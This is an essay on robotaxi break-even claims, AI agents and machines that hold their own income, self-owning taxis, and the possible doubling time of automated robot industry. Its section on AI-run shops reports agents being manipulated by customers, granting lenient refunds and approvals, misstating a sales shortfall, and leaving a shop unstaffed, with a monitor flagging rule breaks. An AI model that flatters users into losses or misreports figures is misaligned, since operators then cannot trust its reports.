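Pony based its claim of break-even in Guangzhou on a two-week average ending on 23 November 2025, soon after the new cars entered service there. Each car brought in RMB 299 a day, after discounts and refunds, from 23 rides, or RMB 13 (less than $2) a ride. Pony counts depreciation, charging, remote assistance, ground staff, maintenance, insurance, parking and network connections as costs, but it didn't give an amount for each, so outsiders can't check the total.

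The Shenzhen figure is better evidence because it covers a whole month, but that month was February, which included the Chinese New Year holiday, when each car averaged 26 rides a day. If the holiday lasted nine days, the cars averaged between 21 and 22 rides a day for the rest of the month.

Outside estimates are available for each of Waymo's costs. The daily costs in the table are yearly figures from the website Live in the Future, divided by 365. The revenue is based on Hubbard's data, which imply that each California car carries passengers for about 90 miles a day, and on an assumed fare of $2 a mile. I chose that fare because Goldman Sachs puts the current price of ride-hailing at more than $2 a mile.

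| Per car per day | Older Waymo car (Jaguar I-PACE) | Newer Waymo car (Ojai) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue at $2 a passenger mile | $180 | $180 |
| Depreciation over four years | $120 | $68 |
| Insurance | $22 | $22 |
| Charging | $5 | $5 |
| Maintenance | $14 | $11 |
| Remote assistance | $5 | $5 |
| Operations and cleaning | $14 | $14 |
| Total cost (before rounding) | $179 | $125 |
| Left over | about $0 | $55 |

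The revenue is probably too low, since Waymo's rides are short and short rides usually cost more per mile. At $3 a mile it would be $270. The costs are just as uncertain. TechNode (2025) gives a range of $100,000 to $200,000 for producing a Waymo car, which puts depreciation between $68 and $137 a day. Goldman Sachs estimates insurance at 50 cents a mile in 2025, or about $86 a day at this mileage, four times the figure in the table. Goldman's estimate of depreciation, 35 cents a mile, is half the older car's. The two sources give fairly similar figures for the combined cost of insurance and depreciation for that car, but this may be a coincidence.

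The other big uncertainty is how much of the driving brings in money. Hubbard found that 47.9 per cent of Waymo's California miles had no rider aboard, up from 41.1 per cent in the previous quarter. Between the two quarters, the cars drove 18 per cent further but gave 3 per cent fewer rides. Empty miles wear out the car and seem to need human help, because remote stops per mile didn't change as the share of empty miles rose. If that share had stayed at 41.1 per cent over the same total distance, each car would have brought in about $23 more a day.

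Hubbard offers several explanations, including preparation for new areas and a fleet that has grown faster than demand. If the fleet has outgrown demand, adding cars reduces what each one earns. Pony's chief executive, James Peng, expects the opposite. He argues that more cars mean shorter waits, which attract more riders and keep each car busier. Both effects are plausible, because extra cars help a sparse fleet until waits are short and then compete for the same passengers.

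### What "unit economics" leaves out

Unit economics covers the revenue and costs that a company can assign to a single unit, here one car. It usually excludes research, head-office staff and the work of opening new cities. In 2025, the year of its first break-even claim, Pony made an adjusted loss of 1.2 billion yuan, according to Caixin Global (2026), while its robotaxi revenue was 116 million yuan.

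wallstreetONLINE's *75 % mehr Umsatz* reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Pony had a gross profit of $7.9 million and an operating loss of $68.7 million. Its operating expenses were therefore about $77 million. Divided among the 2,768 cars it had at the end of September, that is $300 per car per day, while a Shenzhen car took in about $50 a day in February. This overstates the burden on the taxis, because Pony also develops driverless trucks.

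Pony argues that these costs needn't grow with the fleet. With 100,000 cars, the same expenses would come to about $8 per car per day. This argument has some support, since operating expenses rose only about 3 per cent in a year while revenue rose 75 per cent. But the earlier quarter included a one-off development fee of $12.7 million, and without that fee, expenses rose about 24 per cent. A larger fleet also helps pay for head office only if each car earns more than it costs.

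A fleet could replace its worn-out cars without paying for more research, but only while its old software stayed legal and competitive. A taxi company that buys its cars from Pony pays licence fees for the technology, and a taxi that owned itself would presumably have to pay them too.

Pony's list of costs also leaves out the cost of capital, so a car that breaks even on that basis is not yet economically viable. A 10 per cent cost of capital adds about $31 a day for the older Waymo car in the table and $18 for the newer one.

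Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service, has also claimed break-even per car, but it has published less to support the claim. A joint press release by Baidu and Uber puts Apollo Go above 250,000 rides a week and at 17 million rides in total by the end of October 2025. A year later the service had reached 30 cities, according to Baidu (2026), but the robotaxi section of those results gives neither total rides nor a break-even figure. The fleet drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter of 2026, slightly less than its quarterly average over the previous year. Distance is a poor measure of profit, and regulators may have limited the service, but the figure doesn't suggest that Baidu is adding as many profitable cars as it can.

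### Falling prices

Competition can turn a good investment into a bad one even if the machine works perfectly. Suppose rivals buy the newer Waymo car, or something like it, and push fares down until every car, old or new, takes in only $125 a day, which is what the newer car costs. The older car costs about $59 a day to run, so its owner keeps it on the road and collects the remaining $66. But that covers only about 55 per cent of the car's depreciation, which is $120 a day. Keeping old cars in service also helps to keep fares low.

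Goldman Sachs thinks driverless fares could fall to $1 a mile or less in the long term. It also forecasts that depreciation and insurance together will drop from 85 cents a mile in 2025 to 38 cents in 2040. If those are costs per mile driven, and nearly half the miles remain empty, the cost per passenger mile falls from $1.63 to 73 cents. The margin before all other expenses then shrinks from 37 cents a passenger mile at a $2 fare to 27 cents at a $1 fare. Operators could still make money, but an owner who bought a car expecting today's fares to last would earn less than planned.

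Fares may not fall much for some time if few competitors enter the market. Peng told analysts in November 2025 that none of the carmakers and ride-hailing platforms entering the business had fully driverless cars on open roads. He expected the need for permits and safety records to slow them down. Pony is also selling some of its cars to partners such as Sunlight Mobility, and these sales move much of the risk of falling fares to the buyers.

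### A test for a consistent return

There are enough figures for the newer Waymo car to run a test. Assume it costs $100,000, capital costs 10 per cent a year, and insurance, charging and maintenance cost the amounts in the earlier table. Staff of all kinds cost $25 an hour, and some of them are on duty around the clock. If the car averages 17 miles an hour with a passenger aboard, it earns $34 per paid hour at $2 a mile, or $17 at $1 a mile.

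| Working life | Staff on duty | Cost per day | Paid hours needed per day at $2 a mile | Paid hours needed per day at $1 a mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1 per 30 cars | $144 | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| 4 years | 1 per 10 cars | $184 | 5.4 | 10.8 |
| 2 years | 1 per 30 cars | $216 | 6.4 | 12.7 |
| 4 years | 1 per car | $724 | 21.3 | impossible |

On the same assumptions, Waymo's California cars work about 5.3 paid hours a day. That is enough if the cars last four years, one person looks after 30 cars and fares stay at $2 a mile or above. It isn't quite enough with one person per ten cars, and it is well short of the hours needed at $1 a mile. The staff in the table include cleaners and mechanics' helpers as well as remote assistants, so Pony's ratio of one remote assistant to 30 cars wouldn't by itself meet the condition of one person per 30 cars.

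A reasonable standard for this car would be about 1,550 paid hours a year for four years, with no more than one person on duty for every 30 cars. If fares are likely to halve, the standard rises to 3,100 hours. The average should include every car that entered service in the same month, even those that crashed or sat idle, because counting only the survivors would overstate the return. The operator also needs enough cars above the standard to pay for research and head office.

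The equivalent period for Pony's newest cars is six years, the time over which the company depreciates them. The first of them entered commercial service in November 2025, so they can't pass before late 2031, although Pony could publish that group's revenue and costs every year until then.

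## Robots and software agents that hold and spend their own income

Even if Pony's newest cars are still profitable in 2031, they won't hold any of the money they earn. The fares go to Pony or to a partner that has bought the car, and people at those companies decide how much to spend on tyres and on more cars. Almost every profitable robot's income goes entirely to its owner in this way.

Economic autonomy is the ability to earn money and spend it without a human approving each payment. It is separate from profit, because a robotaxi can be profitable for years while people approve all its spending, and a machine with its own account can lose money until the account is empty.

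Very simple machines can meet the definition. If a vending machine's takings went into an account that paid the electricity bill by standing order, nobody would approve each payment, but a person would have made the only real decision when setting up the payments. A software agent with a company's debit card has far more choice about what to buy, although the company can cancel the card at any time. So economic autonomy comes in degrees, depending on how much choice the software has and how easily somebody else can take the money away.

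### Running costs, replacement and growth

A machine with its own income may earn enough to cover only its running costs, to cover those and replace itself when it wears out, or to do both and buy an additional machine.

The robot in the earlier example costs $50,000, lasts five years and costs $10,000 a year to run. An income of $10,000 a year keeps it working. With $20,000 a year, it can also save $10,000 a year and buy its successor at the end of year five. With $30,000 a year, it can buy the successor and one additional robot.

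A robot can cover its running costs without earning enough to replace itself. Suppose somebody buys a robot for $50,000 and it lasts five years. If it earns $12,000 a year and its running costs are $10,000 a year, its bank balance rises by $2,000 a year and it appears to support itself. But by the time it is scrapped, it has used up the original $50,000 investment and saved only $10,000.

Free human help can hide a loss in the same way. If an engineer whose time is worth $50 an hour spends an hour a day on the robot without charging, the robot's accounts leave out about $18,000 a year, which is more than all its recorded running costs.

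### A robot arm that sold its paintings

Arduengo and Sentis observed in 2018 that robots were already suppliers in the economy but hardly ever buyers. Engineers tried to make Gaka-chu ("painter" in Japanese), a six-axis robot arm that paints Japanese characters, both a supplier and a buyer. Kapitonov, Manaenko and colleagues (2023), in *Gaka-Chu*, call it the first economically autonomous robot, meaning that it makes goods people will buy and fully controls how it uses the income. According to ITMO, the Russian university where engineers developed the arm, the original plan was more ambitious, and the robot was supposed to pay its electricity bills and buy whatever services it needed, as well as its art supplies.

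*Gaka-chu* (2022) describes the experiment, which ran from March to September 2021. The robot began with a loan from investors because it needed paint before it had sold anything. Its software chose a keyword, its arm painted the characters for that keyword, and the software listed the painting in an online auction through a smart contract. The robot auctioned four paintings and used the income to buy supplies and repay the investors.

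The sums were small. ITMO reported bids of $800 to $1,600 on four of the robot's works a week after the auction opened. If the four paintings in the experiment sold at those prices, they brought in $3,200 to $6,400 in total. If the arm cost $50,000, Shulman's figure for some of the better industrial robots, that income would have covered 6 to 13 per cent of its price.

The arm took 15 minutes on average to make a drawing, so four took about an hour. Its income depended much more on how many people would pay $800 for a robot's drawing than on its speed. Some buyers were presumably paying for the novelty, so the hundredth drawing would probably sell for less.

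People still set up the canvas, paint and brush, shipped the finished paintings and, according to ITMO, helped create the digital tokens that represented the paintings at auction. Gaka-chu did not buy its own electricity or spare parts; the developers left those purchases to future systems. It therefore covered only part of its running costs and was far from able to pay for another arm. The experiment is better evidence that a machine can receive and spend money than that it can support itself. Painting was also a favourable choice of job, because paint costs very little compared with an $800 picture, while a delivery robot that makes 50 cents a trip has much less to spend on itself.

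### The break-even condition for a software agent

An agent that works entirely online has nothing to ship, so its costs are easier to list. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define an agent as self-funding if its expected revenue over some period, such as a day or a week, is at least as large as its operating cost:

> expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transactions + retries

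Inference is the cost of running the AI model, tools are the outside services the agent pays to use, and cloud is rented computing and storage. Transaction costs are the fees on cryptocurrency payments, and retries are the money spent on failed attempts.

Suppose an agent attempts 20 small jobs a day and customers pay $10 for each one they accept. Every attempt costs $3 in inference and $1 in tools, the server costs $4 a day, and each payment has a 20-cent fee. If customers accept everything, the agent takes in $200 and spends $88. If they accept half, it takes in $100 and spends $86, including $40 on rejected jobs. It loses money if they accept fewer than about 43 per cent of the jobs.

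Switching to a cheaper model doesn't necessarily help. If inference falls to $1.50 an attempt but customers then accept only a quarter of the jobs, the agent takes in $50 a day and spends $55. Qu and colleagues point out that no comprehensive benchmark measures revenue and cost together. An agent's score on a skills test is therefore weak evidence of whether it could pay for itself.

The condition uses expected revenue, which is an average, so an agent without savings could meet it and still run out of money in a bad week. It also has no term for human help. It covers only running costs, which is reasonable for an agent on a rented server because the rent includes the cost of replacing the hardware, but a robot that owned its body would have to save for a replacement.

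### Shops run by AI agents

The most detailed evidence on how well AI agents manage money comes from shops that the startup Andon Labs has set up, at first with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In Project Vend, a Claude-based agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The programmer Willison quotes its instructions in *Project Vend*: it was to generate profits, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Claudius lost money. Anthropic reports that it could have sold a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink, which costs $15 online, for $100, but didn't.

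The second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes newer models, a system that showed Claudius what it had paid for each item, and a procedure that made it check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. The business still could not reliably make a profit on the items customers wanted most.

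Anthropic found the checking procedure much more useful than a second agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive. Seymour cut the number of discounts by about 80 per cent but tripled the number of refunds. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. In one message it reported sales of $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000 but miscalculated the shortfall by about $64.

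Claudius did not have economic autonomy, because Anthropic gave it no way to make payments and a human checked every purchase. People also stocked the shelves and resolved the agents' problems with customers. Anthropic does not say whether the shop's reported profits are net of staff time or the cost of running the models, so it is unclear whether Claudius met even the break-even condition for software agents.

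Its tendency to please people was another weakness. Staff in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal* quickly manipulated a similar vending machine that Andon Labs and Anthropic had put there, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

Andon Labs went further with Andon Market, a gift and book shop that opened in San Francisco on 1 April 2026. The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reports that the lab gave an agent, Luna, $100,000, a corporate credit card and instructions to turn a profit. Luna, which also runs on Claude models, chose the stock and hired the staff. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

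etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) puts the AI agent Luna's revenue and the cost of its AI models at roughly $20,000 each after about five months, with a little over $60,000 of the budget left. A month earlier, Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* had Luna "down $62,000", which doesn't fit with that balance. Either somebody confused the money left with the money lost, or the two figures cover different costs.

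Andon Labs is probably paying some of the shop's bills separately from Luna's budget. Rent is $7,500 a month, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), or $37,500 over five months. If the budget fell by $40,000 and the shop took in $20,000, Luna spent about $60,000. Rent and AI models would take $57,500 of that, leaving $2,500 for stock and the wages of three employees.

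A rough estimate of the full cost is much higher. The shop is open 56 hours a week, according to its website, so keeping one person on duty at an assumed $20 an hour would cost about $4,900 a month. Adding rent and $4,000 for the AI models brings the total to $16,400 a month before any stock, compared with revenue of about $4,000. If Luna sold everything for twice what it paid, it would need sales of about $33,000 a month to break even, eight times its current revenue. Raising prices may not close the gap, since Luna already charges $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

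The AI models cost $4,000 a month, or $48,000 a year. That would pay a human manager $25 an hour for 1,920 hours, close to a full-time job, although Luna works around the clock. But five months is early to judge any new shop, and a human manager might also have lost money at that rent. Andon Labs plans to continue for the full three years of its lease.

Luna has more freedom to spend than Claudius had, but it owns nothing. News Anyway reports that Andon Labs owns the whole business and formally employs the workers. Andon Market's website nevertheless calls the shop "AI-owned" and carries a message signed "Luna, Owner". A monitoring system alerts the lab if Luna breaks its rules, and staff can then step in.

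People at the lab have had to intervene. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of its own attendance policy and recommended dismissal only after people at the lab told it to look for the policy. They then reviewed the decision and carried it out. Entrepreneur reports that Luna also approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson sees the kindness to staff as a good sign, though etailment says he also points to tests in which more ruthless models made more money.

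### A taxi that owns itself

The best-known proposal for a robot that keeps its own income, the self-owning taxi, predates all of these experiments. Mike Hearn, a Bitcoin developer and former Google engineer, spoke about machines as economic agents at the Turing Festival in Edinburgh on 23 August 2013 (Duivestein, 2014, *THE FUTURE OF MONEY*). Hearn presents the taxi as a thought experiment in the BBC's *Could driverless cars own themselves?*

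A passenger's phone requests offers on an online market, and nearby cars reply with prices. The passenger chooses by price, comfort and the car's record of completing rides. The car uses its income to pay for fuel, insurance and maintenance. It also hires human programmers to improve its software and tests each new version on half its pick-ups before deciding whether to keep it. Hearn would have the car hold digital currency, since banks might not want it as a customer. He would also program it to make only a small profit, enough for "a rainy day", so that rides would be cheaper than a corporation's.

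Whether the law would let a car own anything is a separate problem. If it did, the car's accounts might look like those below. The car costs $100,000 and lasts four years, and most of the running costs are close to the estimates for the newer Waymo car. The programmers' fee is an assumption, and the accounts exclude taxes and interest on savings.

| Per year | Low fares | Middle fares | High fares |
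|---|---|---|---|
| Income from fares | $50,000 | $56,500 | $66,000 |
| Insurance | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Charging | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Maintenance | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Cleaning and remote help | $7,000 | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Programmers | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Savings for a replacement | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Left over | $0 | $6,500 | $16,000 |
| Cost of capital at 10 per cent | $6,500 | $6,500 | $6,500 |
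| Economic profit | −$6,500 | $0 | $9,500 |
| Years to save for a second car | never | 15 | 6 |

Economic profit is what remains after all costs, including the cost of capital. Competition tends to push it towards zero, because new taxis enter the market as long as investors can earn more there than elsewhere. At middle fares, a taxi company with shareholders makes zero economic profit, and the $6,500 left over goes to the shareholders as the ordinary return on their money. A taxi that owns itself pays no dividends, so it keeps the $6,500. It could cut its fares by about 12 per cent, taking in $50,000 a year, and still replace itself every four years indefinitely.

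At those fares, the car would never buy a second one. Cars can add to their number only if passengers pay more than it costs to run and replace them. Hearn's rule of keeping profits small therefore conflicts with another part of his proposal, in which cars pool their surplus earnings and order new ones from a factory. At middle fares, 16 cars together could order one new car a year, but at low fares no number of cars could order any.

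Hearn suggests that each new car should pay its "parents" a share of its profits, as a kind of "birth loan", until it has repaid the cost of building it. At a 10 per cent return over four years, the repayments are about $31,500 a year, which is everything the new car has left after running costs at middle fares. It finishes repaying the loan just as it wears out and has no savings for a replacement, so it has to borrow again. The parents receive what shareholders would have received. Even with an interest-free loan, the car would need about 15 years to save enough to replace itself without borrowing. The car in the ledger can operate without paying a return on capital only because somebody gave it the first $100,000.

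David Bailey, a car industry expert at Aston Business School, told the BBC that big fleets would out-compete self-owned cars because of economies of scale in production and purchasing. On the ledger's figures, a fleet that paid 10 per cent less for its cars and about 14 per cent less for everything else could match the self-owned taxi's lowest sustainable fares and still give investors their 10 per cent. That seems achievable for a company buying thousands of cars. Hearn expected one or two large companies to dominate the market, and he proposed the self-owned car partly as a reaction against that.

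### A bad year, a lawsuit and a refused spare part

Suppose the taxi's income falls by 30 per cent for a year and its running costs stay the same. At middle fares, it takes in about $39,500 and can put only $14,500 towards its replacement, $10,500 less than it needs. Its usual surplus makes up the difference in a little over a year and a half. At low fares, it has no usual surplus, so after four years it has only $85,000 towards a $100,000 car. If one year in four were this bad, the taxi would need to take in about $54,000 in each normal year to pay for its replacement.

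Hearn suggests that cars could respond to weak demand by moving to another city or switching themselves off in long-term parking. Parking makes sense only if it makes the car last longer, because a parked car loses the $14,500.

A lawsuit could bankrupt the taxi even in a good year. The taxi's savings grow as the car loses value, so the car and savings together are always worth about $100,000. If a court awards an injured pedestrian $300,000 more than the insurance covers, the taxi loses everything and the pedestrian is still owed $200,000. A fleet of 1,000 cars could pay the same award for $300 per car. More insurance would protect both the taxi and the pedestrian, but an extra $6,500 a year in premiums would use up the whole surplus at middle fares.

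In the last case, the taxi has enough money but can't buy what it needs. Suppose the manufacturer refuses to sell it a $2,000 part. The taxi loses about $155 in fares every day it is off the road. Hearn accepts that some people would refuse to do business with machines. He answers that a computer can prove which software it is running, so a trading partner could check that the car would not cheat. That might persuade a nervous mechanic, but not a manufacturer with its own taxi fleet, which gains when a competitor is off the road. If a machine shop could copy the part for $10,000, the taxi would spend about a year and a half's surplus on it. If the part is a chip that only one company can make, the taxi can't get back to work at any price it could pay.

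## How fast robots that build robots could multiply

At middle fares, a self-owning taxi would need about 15 years to save for a second car. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a senior researcher at Coefficient Giving, imagines a robot that would earn back its purchase price in six weeks. It costs $30,000, works around the clock and replaces labour at $30 an hour, so it earns $720 a day.

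Suppose the owner spends all the income on more robots, doubling the fleet each time it has earned its own price. After eleven months there are 256 robots. After 33 doublings, which take less than four years, there are 8.6 billion, more than one for every person alive. (The example leaves out electricity and repairs, but a robot that spent half its income on them would only need twice as long.)

Binder doesn't expect this to happen. His own estimate of the doubling time for a fully automated economy is about a year.

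### Why six weeks is too fast

One owner can count on $30 an hour because a few hundred extra robots don't change the going rate for labour, but billions of robots would lower it. If robots earned $3 an hour, payback would take 14 months. At 68 cents an hour, a robot with a five-year life would earn just enough to pay for its replacement, and the fleet would stop growing.

But cheaper labour also makes robots cheaper to build. If the price of a robot and the price of its work both fell tenfold, the payback period would still be six weeks. So we can't infer from falling prices how fast robots could multiply. Today's payback period is also a poor guide, because it is the ratio of two prices that would both change enormously.

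The firmer limit is physical. For the world's robots to double every six weeks, the factories, the machine tools inside them, the steel mills and the power stations would have to double every six weeks too. A single buyer can ignore this limit because other people have already built the spare capacity.

### Learning curves and converted car factories

In many industries, the cost of making one unit falls by a roughly constant percentage each time production doubles. Economists call this a learning curve. Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, used one in January 2025 to estimate the future cost of humanoids. He started from about 10,000 robots a year at $100,000 each and assumed a 20 per cent fall per doubling, the rate for solar power:

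> cost after *n* doublings = $100,000 × 0.8ⁿ

Ten doublings multiply production by about 1,000, to 10 million robots a year, and cut the cost to about $10,700, which Todd rounds to $10,000.

The answer depends heavily on the 20 per cent learning rate. Todd cites estimates between 5 and 40 per cent for other industries. After ten doublings, the robot would cost about $60,000 at 5 per cent and about $600 at 40 per cent. The ten doublings could also take five years or fifty, because a learning curve relates cost to output rather than time.

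A $10,000 robot that works continuously for three years costs about 40 cents an hour, before maintenance and electricity. Todd thinks the AI that controls it might cost $10 an hour at first, 25 times as much. If so, the cost of early robot labour would depend more on computing than on hardware. He expects the AI's cost to fall by two-thirds each year, to about one cent an hour after six years.

Todd uses car factories to estimate how fast robot production could expand. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing roughly 1,500 kilograms each. If converted factories produced half that weight in 80-kilogram robots, they would make about 840 million a year. Todd rounds this up to a billion and thinks the conversion might take less than five years. He expects the expansion to take much longer without the car factories. Tesla's car production more than doubled in many of its years, but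 even at one doubling a year, going from 10,000 robots to a billion would take 17 years. He guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster than anything in the historical record.

Weight is a crude measure of what a factory can make, because a press that stamps car doors can't cut the gears for a robot's knee. Shulman's estimate of a billion robots also relies on weight. Todd acknowledges that some component, such as a particular sensor, might be the bottleneck, and asks readers who know about manufacturing how feasible the conversion is.

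*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, looks for the bottleneck by comparing the world's output of each component with the number that a humanoid needs. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful, but high-precision reducers, the gearboxes that lower a motor's speed to increase its turning force, are scarce. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid needs about six, so production could not exceed about 500,000 humanoids a year even if no other product used any. Making a billion humanoids a year would require 2,000 times today's reducer output. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* points to the same weakness, reporting that actuators, the units that move a robot's joints, are a humanoid's most expensive components and come from one of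 the least developed groups of suppliers.

Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and Denain and Rivière expect output to rise. They consider a scenario in which demand surges at the end of 2027, after robots become able to do most manual work. In that case, they think factories could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. About 16,000 were made in 2025, so output would double eight or nine times in five years. Even 10 million a year would be 100 times less than Todd's billion.

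Building factories causes most of the initial delay. A new one takes six to nine months to build in China if cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Ford converted a plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Wartime production gives some idea of how fast output can grow after that when the need is urgent. American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber started from almost nothing and took four years to become an industry, despite enormous government spending.

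All these figures assume that ordinary people run the factories. Denain and Rivière leave out robots that help build robots, because they expect them to matter only after factories have produced the first few waves of robots.

### Three stages and a one-year doubling

In their research note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar start where that analysis stops and divide the growth of automated industry into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, as in Shulman's scenario with phones and headsets. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would increase physical output roughly tenfold, by multiplying a twofold gain from more productive workers, a threefold gain from better-run firms and a twofold gain from office workers moving into manual jobs.

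This increase happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. The estimate of its size may also be too high. The best firms are presumably productive partly because they employ the best workers, so multiplying the two gains would count some of the same improvement twice.

The second stage is fully autonomous robot factories. From then on, Davidson and Hadshar measure speed by how long the number of robots takes to double. In the last stage, nanotechnology, very small machines build things. Davidson and Hadshar expect these machines to multiply even faster, because small objects take less time to make.

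Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time for robot factories in two ways. One compares the value factories add in a year with the value of their buildings and equipment. American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note says "billion" for both figures, which must be a mistake.) If all of that added value went into new factories and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. They expect better management by AI to make production two to four times faster, which brings the doubling time to a year or less.

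The other method starts with a payback period. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot might do three times as much work by running day and night, and double that by matching the most productive workers, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar think this is too fast, partly because of the factory costs that Shulman conceded. How much those costs slow growth depends on how much of the robot's price pays for the factory. Suppose a fifth of the price, or $20,000, pays for the factory, whose cost is now spread over ten years. If the industry doubles every *T* years, each robot has to cover $200,000 ÷ *T* for factories and $80,000 for everything else, and it earns $240,000 × *T* before the next doubling. Earnings equal costs when *T* is about 1.1 years. If the whole price paid for the factory,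 *T* would be about two years.

Building factories quickly also costs more. They now take one or two years to build, and a five-month doubling time would require new ones within weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen their estimate of the doubling time to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about one year, assuming that human mental work makes up half the cost of a robot and that AI could do this work for almost nothing.

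So both methods give a doubling time of about a year, but only after adjustments as large as the figures they adjust. Davidson and Hadshar trust the payback method less. They put the initial doubling time at around a year in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix. Either would be a big change, because the most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

They also expect the doublings to get faster as robots become easier to make. Judging from learning curves in other industries, they think the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If it takes three doublings, the first three last a year each, the next three six months each, and the three after that three months each. Continued forever, this pattern would fit an unlimited number of doublings into six years, which is impossible, so it has to break down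 at some point.

Davidson and Hadshar put the shortest doubling time that robots might reach at days or weeks, based on how fast animals multiply. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. The comparison is optimistic for robots because a rat finds most of its inputs ready-made, like the machine von Neumann imagined among floating parts, while a robot industry has to mine and refine its own.

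### Von Neumann's growth model

American manufacturers also make breakfast cereal and medicine, and the $2.6 trillion includes both. A better estimate has to follow what each industry uses and ask whether the others could supply it. Von Neumann published a method for this in 1937, a decade before his lectures on self-reproducing machines. It finds the fastest rate at which an economy can expand if every industry grows in step. QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)*, a lecture with computer code, sets out a version for any number of goods. In the input-output form that Binder uses, each good has to satisfy one equation:

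> yearly output = amount used up in production + growth rate × stock that producers need

The first term on the right includes wear and tear as well as ingredients. The last term is the output used to expand the stock, which allows more production later. When the economy grows at its maximum rate, nothing is left to consume.

Take an invented economy with only two goods, machines and materials.

| To make one unit a year | Machines used up | Materials used up | Machines in place |
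|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Suppose the economy makes 100 machines a year, which takes 40 units of materials. Making materials uses up a fifth of the materials produced, so the economy has to make 50 units to have 40 left over.

The machine industry needs 60 machines in place and wears out 10 a year. The materials industry needs 40 in place and wears out five. Together they have 100 machines, make 100 more a year and wear out 15. The stock therefore grows by 85 machines a year for every 100 in place, a rate of 0.85 a year. New machines start work as soon as they are finished, so the growth compounds continuously and the stock doubles in 0.69 ÷ 0.85 years, or about ten months.

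Now suppose that making a machine uses up 0.95 machines instead of 0.1. Out of 100 new machines, 95 replace those worn out by making machines and five replace those worn out by making materials, so the stock doesn't grow. It would shrink if machines wore out any faster. Machines still make machines all year round, but they only replace themselves, like the self-owning taxi at low fares. This is the Hawkins–Simon limit, named after David Hawkins and Herbert Simon, who worked out when an economy can produce more than it uses up. QuantEcon calls such an economy "productive".

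The limit is a long way off in this example. With 0.6 machines in place and 0.95 worn out per year, each machine in the machine industry would be lasting less than eight months. Smaller changes have smaller effects:

| Change to the two-good economy | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 10 months |
| All machines last half as long | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Materials take twice as many machines to make | 0.57 | 15 months |
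| New machines enter service after one year | 0.51 | 16 months |
| People consume half of the surplus | 0.43 | 20 months |
| New machines enter service after two years | 0.39 | 21 months |
| Making a machine uses up 0.95 machines | 0 | never |

Halving the working life of every machine lengthens the doubling time by only two months, although a short life can ruin an individual owner. The effect on doubling time is small because, when the stock doubles every ten months, few machines are old enough to need replacing.

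Von Neumann also proved that there are prices at which the interest rate equals the growth rate. In this example, suppose a machine costs $30,000 and a unit of materials costs $29,250. A firm that makes one machine a year has $18,000 worth of machines. It sells its output for $30,000, spends $11,700 on materials and $3,000 on replacing worn machines, and keeps $15,300, a return of 85 per cent on the value of its machines. The same calculation for a firm that makes materials also gives 85 per cent. The financial return therefore equals the physical growth rate, unlike in Shulman's example. A robot can pay for itself in six weeks only while scarce human labour still sets the price of its work.

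The proof assumes that the economy produces every good it uses, which amounts to full closure. Human labour breaks this assumption because factories use it but can't make it. If each new machine needed some labour, the stock of machines could keep doubling every ten months only if the labour supply doubled as quickly or machines came to need less labour.

### Binder's calculation for 402 industries

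Binder applied the method to American industry, using the government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Companion tables record the equipment and buildings each industry holds. The economist Wassily Leontief, who developed such tables in the 1930s, used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. This is good evidence for the method over five years in an economy whose industries stayed broadly the same, but an economy being reorganised to build robots would be a much harder test.

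Binder assumes that AI can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost and can therefore operate robots as well as a person could. He keeps the production methods of 2017 and allows no other new technology. Under these assumptions, an economy that reinvests everything doubles its physical output roughly once a year. Data for other advanced economies give similar results. Even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computer chips makes little difference, because they are such a small part of total output.

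Output grows so much more slowly today because people consume about four-fifths of it, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. There is also little reason to build extra factories without workers to staff them, a limit that Binder's automated economy avoids because each new factory comes with its own workforce.

Binder measures growth in physical goods rather than GDP, because prices would change too much for GDP to be a useful measure. An economy growing at the maximum rate would mostly make machinery, materials, energy and factories, so it could double every year without improving what people consume.

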